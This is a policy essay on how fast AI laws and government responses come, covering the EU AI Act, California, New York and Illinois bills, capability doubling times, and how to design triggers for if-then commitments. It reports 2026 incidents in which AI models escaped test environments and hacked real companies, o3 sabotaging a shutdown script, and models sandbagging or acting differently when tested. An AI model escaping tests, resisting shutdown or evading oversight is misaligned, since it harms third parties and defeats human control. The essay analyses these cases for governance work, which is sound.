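The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring, so it had no obvious category for a model with many uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the Council adopted a position that mostly postponed the problem by letting the Commission decide later how the rules should apply to general-purpose systems. Parliament was still working on its position, and its June 2023 text included duties for developers of such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation instead, and the dispute nearly stopped the Act from passing. The final deal placed basic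 duties on developers of all general-purpose models and stricter ones on developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

So ChatGPT did force a rewrite, although governments had been discussing general-purpose systems in the Council since 2021 and would probably have included something about them anyway. The EU was also lucky that the AI Act took longer than usual. By Parliament's figures, laws agreed at this stage of the procedure in its 2014–2019 term took about 18 months on average. At that speed, the EU would have finished the Act in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT, with little in it about the models that governments now worry about most.

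The last two years of the count are an implementation delay that legislators chose. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them for another year (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The delay was probably shorter in practice, since most large Western developers signed a voluntary code of practice in the summer of 2025. But enforcement also requires staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National governments were late as well. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission about their contact points for enforcement, which were due the previous August.

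The EU kept these dates for general-purpose models but postponed others. Rules for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply in August 2026, and companies were worried because the technical standards and guidelines weren't ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that many of those rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

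The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, and legislators split it off from a larger package to speed it up, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline and 250 days after the proposal. The Act itself took 1,198 days. The EU can evidently amend a law fairly quickly, at least when it is relaxing an imminent deadline.

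### California, New York and Illinois

American states have moved faster, partly because their bills are much narrower. Most of the dates for New York come from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* and BillTrack50's *NY S06953*, and those for Illinois from LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Bill | Introduced | Days to pass the legislature | Days until signed or vetoed | Days from signature to effect | Total |
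|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | 204 | 31 (vetoed) | – | – |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 249 | 16 | 94 | 359 |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 99 | 190 | 378 | 667 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 3 February 2026 (as SB 3312) | 115 | 38 | 179 | 332 |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it picked out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder frontier AI law that mostly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It came into force 694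 days after SB 1047 was introduced.

Both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act within 99 days of its introduction, but the governor then took almost twice as long to sign it. New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if legislators promise to amend it straight afterwards (New York Law Journal, 2025). Technology companies lobbied hard during those months, and the final text was weaker than the version the legislature had passed and closer to California's (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The promised amendments became law on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*). This settled the text 387 days after the bill was introduced, and the duties begin in January 2027.

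The measured time to pass a law can depend heavily on the start date, as it does in Illinois. SB 315 dates from January 2025, but it appears to have been a placeholder, which Illinois legislators often keep ready for late use. It was first amended on 11 May 2026. The legislature took 490 days to pass the bill counting from the placeholder, and 18 counting from the amendment. A separate frontier AI bill, SB 3312, had been in committee since February 2026. The table counts from that month because that is when the public could first read such a proposal in this session.

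Even 115 days is quick for a law that the House passed by 110 votes to 0. Legislators could borrow heavily from California and New York, so they had much less to draft or debate. Illinois added its own requirement for annual audits by outside experts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), these audits start in January 2028 at the earliest, a lag of at least 697 days.

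### Which steps take the time

Voting accounts for almost none of the time needed to pass an AI law. In all these cases, the long waits came when national governments in the EU, or the governors of New York and California, wanted a different text and had the power to block the law. A legislature can shorten its own procedure and still wait months for a governor to agree.

Committees matter mainly because most bills never leave them. In New York, about 96% of bills stop there without a vote, according to the New York State Assembly (2026). Average times for enacted laws therefore leave out most bills, and the typical AI bill never becomes law.

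A law may also need detailed rules before companies have to change anything. US federal agencies normally publish a draft rule, take public comments for 30 to 60 days, respond to them and publish a final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. These steps could be finished in a few months, but they often take much longer at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012) that OSHA's standards had taken more than seven years on average since 1981. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. OSHA spent much of that time gathering evidence that would hold up in court. It is unusually slow, so its average shows how long AI rules could take rather than how long they are likely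 to take. SB 53 avoids most of this delay because its main duties apply to developers directly, without further rules.

Companies can then go to court, where the makers of lead additives spent more than two years. Treaties have to wait for ratification, which took over 15 months for the Montreal Protocol and more than four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### How much AI changes during the delay

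If some measure of AI capability doubles every *D* months, and a law takes *L* months, then by the time the law takes effect the measure has grown by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

If *D* is 4, a law that takes 24 months spans six doublings, a factor of 64. An emergency order that takes two months spans half a doubling, a factor of 1.4.

The usual measure for *D* is the **time horizon**, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it for software tasks. The forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that in January 2026 METR revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, about 4.3 months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports its February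 2026 estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months.

| Delay | *D* = 4 (illustration) | *D* = 4.3 (METR) | *D* = 4.7 (AISI) | *D* = 8 (AISI's earlier estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month order | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Illinois SB 315, 332 days | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| California SB 53, 359 days | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
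| New York RAISE Act, 667 days | 45 | 34 | 25 | 6.7 |
| 24-month law | 64 | 48 | 34 | 8 |

The formula is very sensitive to *D* over long delays. AISI found that leaving any single model out of its data could move the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range puts the factor for a 24-month law between 28 and 58, though it hardly matters for a two-month order. For the EU's five years, the formula gives a factor of more than 10,000, which is close to meaningless because these trends begin well after the Commission proposed the Act.

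Progress may also be faster than the trend. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, could complete 16-minute cyber tasks 80% of the time. A 34-fold increase over two years would raise that task length to about nine hours. Within roughly eight months, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

AISI then had trouble measuring further progress because its longest task takes 12 hours. METR had a similar problem with its older tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A legislature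 that wrote a particular test score into a bill might find the test obsolete before the law took effect.

### Why the factor can mislead

"Sixty-four times" describes only the length of the tasks. Doubling the time horizon doesn't mean doubling the danger, and it may not even be a constant step in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that getting from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. Lewis (2026) makes the broader point in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units in the way that a thermometer does.

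Some well-known errors in time horizons affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out of the formula. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10%.

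*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more serious criticism. It compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long. A constant gap of that size would cancel too. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted, and slower growth would make *D* larger. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only four months.

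Progress is probably slower on work that computers can't check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is little reassurance about hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. A better reason for caution is that AISI ran its simulated attacks against small, undefended networks, so its results don't show what models could do against well-protected ones. Danger could also grow faster than the measure, for instance if a modest improvement let a model complete the last step of an attack, where it had always failed before.

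The law may also change as AI does. SB 53 requires developers to keep their safety frameworks up to date, so a duty from 2026 can still make sense for a model from 2028. The stalled Illinois bill would have had a state department recommend new definitions as the technology changed. New York went further and created an office that can issue rules itself, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The state normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so even an uncontroversial update would take perhaps three months. By AISI's estimate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by slightly more than half in that time.

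## What did governments do after the AI incidents of 2026?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar events over the next two months. By early December the US government had responded with a voluntary agreement, a task force, subpoenas and a private request to stop some research, but Congress had passed no law in response. California enacted two laws on checking AI systems, but legislators had introduced both bills more than a year before the incidents.

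### How late the disclosures came

Google's models hacked three companies in May. Google confirmed this on 18 September, 110 to 140 days later, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*). An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made this public on 24 September, 98 days later. He had just spoken by telephone with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and he complained that the company had taken too long. His government said that the agent had not accessed personal information.

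Both figures are upper limits on the reporting lag, because governments may have known of the events before the public did, possibly months before. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies had been telling American officials since the summer about their models' progress towards breaking encryption, but that this stayed secret for months.

Sometimes the company doesn't know about an incident either. Anthropic found the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs. A reporting deadline, like the 24 hours in Britain's cyber bill, does little if it runs only from when the company notices the incident. A duty to search the logs would probably have shortened the delay more. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it requires companies to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

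Google's late disclosure also deprived other companies of a chance to check their own tests, which might have revealed their problems sooner. The same startup, Irregular, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies' systems. It said that Meta's case involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Because these incidents shared a contractor, they were not fully independent warnings, which supports Narayan's view that existing good practice would have prevented them.

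Part of the delay came before any of these dates. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A month later, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Even a government that learns of every incident within a day may not hear of such warnings unless employees can safely report them outside the company.

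### The responses, by date

The table below counts days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and gives a range where only the month is known. Many of the dates come from Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* and *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

| Day | Date | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 July | First bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems | Proposed |
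| 42–71 | September | Republican senators block attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills | Proposed |
| 42–71 | September | Florida seeks to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards | Proposed (needs a court order) |
| 50 | 9 September | California sets up systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors | Binding |
| 70 | 29 September | President Trump orders agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" | Binding, on agencies only |
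| 70 | 29 September | Six companies sign an accord on AI safety at the White House | Voluntary |
| 75 | 4 October | Trump announces a task force, which is to report within 120 days | Voluntary (no duties for companies) |
| 72–102 | October | Anthropic pauses cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Voluntary |
| 86 | 15 October | News breaks of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Binding |
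| 87 | 16 October | Three federal bodies publish ten practices for handling incidents in testing | Voluntary |
| 97 | 26 October | News breaks that the FTC has demanded testimony from Anthropic executives | Binding |
| 103–132 | November | Google largely stops its cryptography research | Voluntary |
| 120 | 18 November | California receives recommendations for further state action | Proposed |
| 134 | 2 December | The NSA advises organisations to replace vulnerable encryption immediately | Voluntary |
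| 139 | 7 December | News breaks that the NSA is considering rules for AI-powered cryptography research | Proposed |

None of the binding measures limits how a company trains, tests or releases a model. Trump's order is about vocabulary. The FTC can make companies hand over documents, but it was using powers it already had to protect consumers. The California laws are about the people who check AI systems rather than the companies that build them. Both bills dated from early 2025, so the incidents can't have prompted them, but the incidents may have made the bills easier to sign, much as thalidomide helped a drug bill Congress was already considering.

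Someone proposed a shutdown bill after two days, but that is weak evidence of how fast a government can act, because a single legislator can introduce a bill. Senate negotiations had not produced a law by early December. Under Liu's rule, statements and consultations don't end the decision lag, so the federal lag was still running after 139 days.

The FTC's investigation is harder to interpret than the other measures. The agency asked both companies about recent security incidents and safeguards, but it also requested marketing materials and privacy policies. It then sought testimony from executives at Anthropic, which had warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny. Anthropic has also argued more prominently than any other company for slowing AI development, which the administration opposes. The subpoenas could be a response to the incidents, to Anthropic's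 politics, or to both. An agency with broad existing powers can act quickly, but it can also choose targets for reasons that have little to do with the danger.

Trump promised an "AI Force" on 19 September and announced it on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is one of its vice chairs. Its members will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). If Clayton meets his 120-day deadline, his assessment of AI's risks and opportunities will be ready around 1 February 2027, 195 days after OpenAI's disclosure. If AISI's trend continues, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete will have grown by a factor of about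 2.6 between those two dates. Any legislation he recommends would come later.

### The September order and accord

The executive order and the industry accord that headlines linked on 29 September are separate. The White House's order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Trump also asked Congress to write the new name into law.

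OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a one-page safety accord that sets out four layers of control: the companies' internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also said they would work to stop their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

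Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord allows, in vague terms, for later laws or regulations. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

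The accord has one clear advantage over DuPont's 1975 promise on CFCs, because the AI companies accepted outside auditors instead of judging for themselves. Public promises can also have some legal force in the United States, because the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers about what they do. But it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to work towards preventing something.

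The accord doesn't commit the government to a response in advance either. The government didn't say what it would do if an auditor reported a serious problem or a company stopped cooperating. After the next incident, officials would have to decide what to do from scratch, although they would have better information if the audits worked.

### The NSA's request

VandeHei reports that the administration asked three AI companies to pause research on the mathematics behind encryption, partly because officials feared that China could steal the results. This unannounced request was the most restrictive federal action of the year. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told both the NSA, the US government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, and a federal centre that tests AI models that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress in this area. The companies had not broken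 encryption, but they believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Two anonymous sources said all three companies had paused by early December, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. VandeHei was less sure that all three had. The sources also said the NSA was considering rules under which people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant finding first. It isn't clear whether the government means these as formal requirements or who would enforce them.

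OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said they had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. They planned to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

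The statement did not mention a pause, and the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A day later, Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about codebreaking research, which he called a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. These positions are compatible, but the companies seem less enthusiastic about the pause than Altman's remarks alone would suggest.

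Outsiders cannot calculate the reporting lag because the companies chose not to publish the exact dates of their discoveries. The government seems to have taken months to warn the public after learning of the problem. One reason for secrecy was that a detailed warning could have helped attackers. On 2 December, the NSA and technology companies announced that some important cryptography was weaker than people had believed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, then fell sharply. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, and an earlier warning would have brought that benefit sooner.

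The pause also had drawbacks. One source told Reuters that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicted that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. This is a strong objection to a long ban, but a weaker one to a short pause if defenders use the time to replace vulnerable systems.

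VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He gives no names or dates, so nobody can put these cases in a table. If he is right, a count of public measures understates how much the US government did. But outsiders can't judge whether hidden decisions responded to real dangers, and companies can't learn from them what the government will allow.

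### The case for voluntary measures

The Trump administration had settled on its general approach before the Hugging Face incident. On 21 May, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, which attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (The White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

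The incidents barely changed this position. Earlier in September, Trump had dismissed AI safety warnings as a hoax, and on 19 September he promised not to hinder the industry's growth "in any way". At the end of the month, the vice president still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

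Voluntary measures can be fast and specific, which is a better argument for them than the fear of stifling growth. The ten practices of 16 October urged developers to limit the tools and networks available to AI agents during tests, and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. This advice closely matched what had gone wrong, and it took 87 days, while the fastest of OSHA's workplace standards took 15 months. If the incidents were mainly failures of testing practice at a handful of companies, a prompt list of better practices may have done more good than a law that arrived in 2028.

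Competition with China is a reason to avoid rules that slow American companies substantially, but it is a weaker reason to avoid audits or incident reports, which take little of a developer's time. It can also support stricter rules. When officials feared that China might steal research on encryption, they asked American companies to slow down. The companies are responsible for their own security, so an administration worried about theft has some reason to set minimum security standards.

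### The case against them

Google's disclosure is probably the best evidence for the critics. It came after a newspaper inquiry, at least 110 days after the incidents, though Google had ample staff to report them sooner. The accord also relies on executives to take auditors' warnings seriously, and on the day the companies signed it, news broke that OpenAI's executives had dismissed warnings from their own employees.

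Voluntary cooperation also has legal limits. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Altman agreed the same day. A week later news broke that four paying subscribers to AI chatbots had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever the merits of the case, a company that follows a legal requirement is safer than one that agrees with its competitors to slow down.

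Public opinion favors the critics. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Critics can also point to political donations. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who attended the September meeting, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donations make self-policing harder for the public to trust, though they don't show that money bought the accord, since the administration opposed regulation for other reasons too.

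Voluntary measures do not rule out legislation. Anthropic, which signed the accord, circulated a draft federal AI safety bill in October, though safety advocates found it weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress. The accord could make a law easier to pass by getting companies used to audits, or it could give Congress a reason to wait. There isn't enough evidence yet to say which.

### What one year can show

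It is too early to call the lack of a federal law a failure to respond. The American drug law was still about six months away at the same point after thalidomide's withdrawal in West Germany, and even the FDA's rapid withdrawal of DES took seven months. The harm in 2026 was also mild. The models broke into real systems, but nobody is known to have died, and the Australian portal held only aggregate data. The internet worm of 1988 did similarly mild harm, and it led to no rules on safer design either.

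As with asbestos, the measured response time depends on the starting date. The accord came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, but only 17 days after Amodei's essay and four days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned in early September with a warning that went viral. Any of these could have prompted the meeting at the White House, as could the elections due on 3 November. Counting from July treats everything that followed as a response to one event, which is probably wrong.

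One administration with firm views on regulation also can't show how governments in general would act. Other countries responded, but there is little evidence that they took binding action faster. Albanese complained publicly, and Burnham set up a Cabinet committee. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, day 12, because legislators had fixed that date two years earlier. This is a good example of a decision made in advance, although the timing was luck and having the power doesn't mean the Commission will use it.

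Under the same American administration, and in the same months, officials received warnings about models that had broken into other organisations' systems and about models that might one day break encryption. The government responded to the break-ins, which had real victims, with a voluntary accord and advice. It responded to the danger to encryption, which was still largely prospective, by asking for an immediate halt to research and starting to draft rules. So the amount of harm already done does not seem to have decided how strict the response was. The encryption response was more likely stricter because the NSA already had codebreaking experts and a direct interest in the subject, and could approach the companies without waiting for Congress. No federal agency was as well placed to deal with AI agents escaping their tests.

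## What should count as a trigger, and who decides that it has been met?

For dangers that would be hard to reverse, the best trigger is probably a test showing that an unreleased model has a dangerous capability or is close to having it. Incidents and misuse are harder to dispute, but they often come after the first harm. A public agency with legal access to the model is better placed than the developer to declare the trigger met, because the developer may lose a great deal by doing so. The US government had no such arrangement in 2026.

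### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His main example is a model that could give novices expert-level advice on making chemical or biological weapons.

He defines the capability as being able to give someone with no relevant expertise, and a moderate amount of time and money, a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. The risk is that anyone with access to such a model would in effect have an expert adviser, whereas very few people now have both the expertise and the wish to use it this way.

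Two safeguards must then be in place. People who try hard to get this advice from the model must reliably fail, and the developer must store the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. The safeguards must be ready by the time the model has the capability, whenever that is. If they aren't, the developer may not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development once the capability looks close.

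Testing is the hardest part. An ideal experiment would compare how well two groups of novices could make a weapon, one with the model's help and one without, but nobody can run it. Researchers could substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, though these are still slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers these badly is unlikely to give good advice on making a weapon, but answering them well doesn't show that it can.

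Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards start when tests show that the capability is near. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had such a buffer, which allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. The developer then has to show that the model is safe enough, rather than wait for someone to show that it's dangerous. The buffer also makes the trigger easier to meet. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed their thresholds.

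Such commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can accept the same one. Someone who expects the capability next year also expects the safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the commitment to require little more than some testing. But if the test results are ambiguous, the two are likely to disagree again.

### Tripwire capabilities

Karnofsky calls the capability in such a commitment a tripwire. Later that year Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six:

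- helping a novice to make a basic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to develop advanced ones
- raising such a state's hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable security flaws
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, far more cost-effective
- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it

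He lists a capability only if it poses a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The danger also has to be hard to guard against at short notice. If a fix is cheap, companies can apply it without waiting for a trigger. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks would notice early cases and improve their defences, perhaps before the losses became enormous.

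Each tripwire should also suggest a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For the novice example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could then show that, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

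He thought the case for the two hacking tripwires was probably weaker than the case for some of the others, partly because defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. Yet cybersecurity was the first area in which OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at its Critical level. A government that had set triggers only for the dangers it considered worst might have had no response ready for hacking.

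### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | How early it comes | What people can dispute | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Earliest, since developers can forecast it before training | Whether the amount says much about danger | Stay below the line and improve the model in other ways |
| Test result | Before release, if testers have access | Whether the test reflects real use | Test without much effort, or train the model to do badly |
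| Expert panel's finding | At any stage | The members' judgement and independence | Influence appointments or withhold data |
| Incident | After something goes wrong, though sometimes before serious harm | The cause and the importance | Avoid looking, or report late |
| Observed use in the world | Usually after release | Whether AI made the difference | Hide the use, or stop monitoring for it |

Computing power is the only one of the five that a developer can calculate precisely in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends it as the main trigger for a pause in AI development because it is objective and allows early action. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, or ten trillion trillion. An American order set the reporting threshold at 10^26, but the government has since revoked it.

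Computing power is a poor measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, so a developer can add a capability without coming near a compute threshold. The threshold is also hard to set. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a threshold below the level of the best current models may burden harmless ones, while a threshold at that level may come too late. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that such thresholds help identify models to examine but cannot govern what happens after training.

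Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that computing power should be only a first filter, and recommend capability tests as the main trigger. In theory they would prefer to measure risk itself, as other industries do. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that well. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest deciding how much risk is acceptable and using that to help set the capability threshold.

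Test results depend on how hard the testers try. A model can seem harmless until someone gives it better instructions or more tools, and a developer that would rather not find a capability can stop testing early. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

An expert panel can consider evidence that no single test covers, but its finding depends on the time and data it has. For example, a government that had made the 1925 committee on leaded petrol its only trigger would not have acted.

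An advantage of using incidents as triggers is that they have already happened. Developers could hardly deny the break-ins of 2026, although they could delay disclosing them or fail to search their logs. Incident triggers therefore need reporting systems, but *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

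Observed misuse, such as criminals using a particular model to attack companies, is the best evidence that a danger exists in practice. It works well as a trigger where harm builds up gradually, as with fraud, but badly where the first case could be catastrophic.

Governments can combine these triggers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using capability tests alongside analysis of what attackers are doing and how much damage they could cause. A government that waits until all three point to danger will often act late, but acting on any one of them will produce more false alarms.

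### Indications and warning for loss of control

Loss of control is especially hard to turn into a trigger because nobody has seen a full case of it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. The report calls a behaviour to watch for an "indicator", and documented evidence that it is happening an "indication".

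They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal outside training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models, found one indication of self-preservation. In 79 of 100 early trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that would have shut it down during a task.

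The report sets out warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

This is a helpful way to organise evidence, but officials would struggle to use it as a trigger. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it reached a real company's systems, which suggests at least Level 2. Together with similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, it might count as Level 3. Some indicators are also very broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat security flaws in AI-written code as an indication that models pursue the wrong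 goal, but ordinary programming mistakes can also produce such flaws, so using them as a trigger would cause constant false alarms.

The levels have no specific government measures attached, so they are thresholds rather than triggers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. A government using the scale would therefore have to attach its main measures to Levels 2 and 3, where the evidence is most open to dispute.

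### How often would an alarm be false?

Suppose that 5% of new frontier models are really dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why a positive result can mean less than it seems to. Out of 1,000 models, the test would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
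| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

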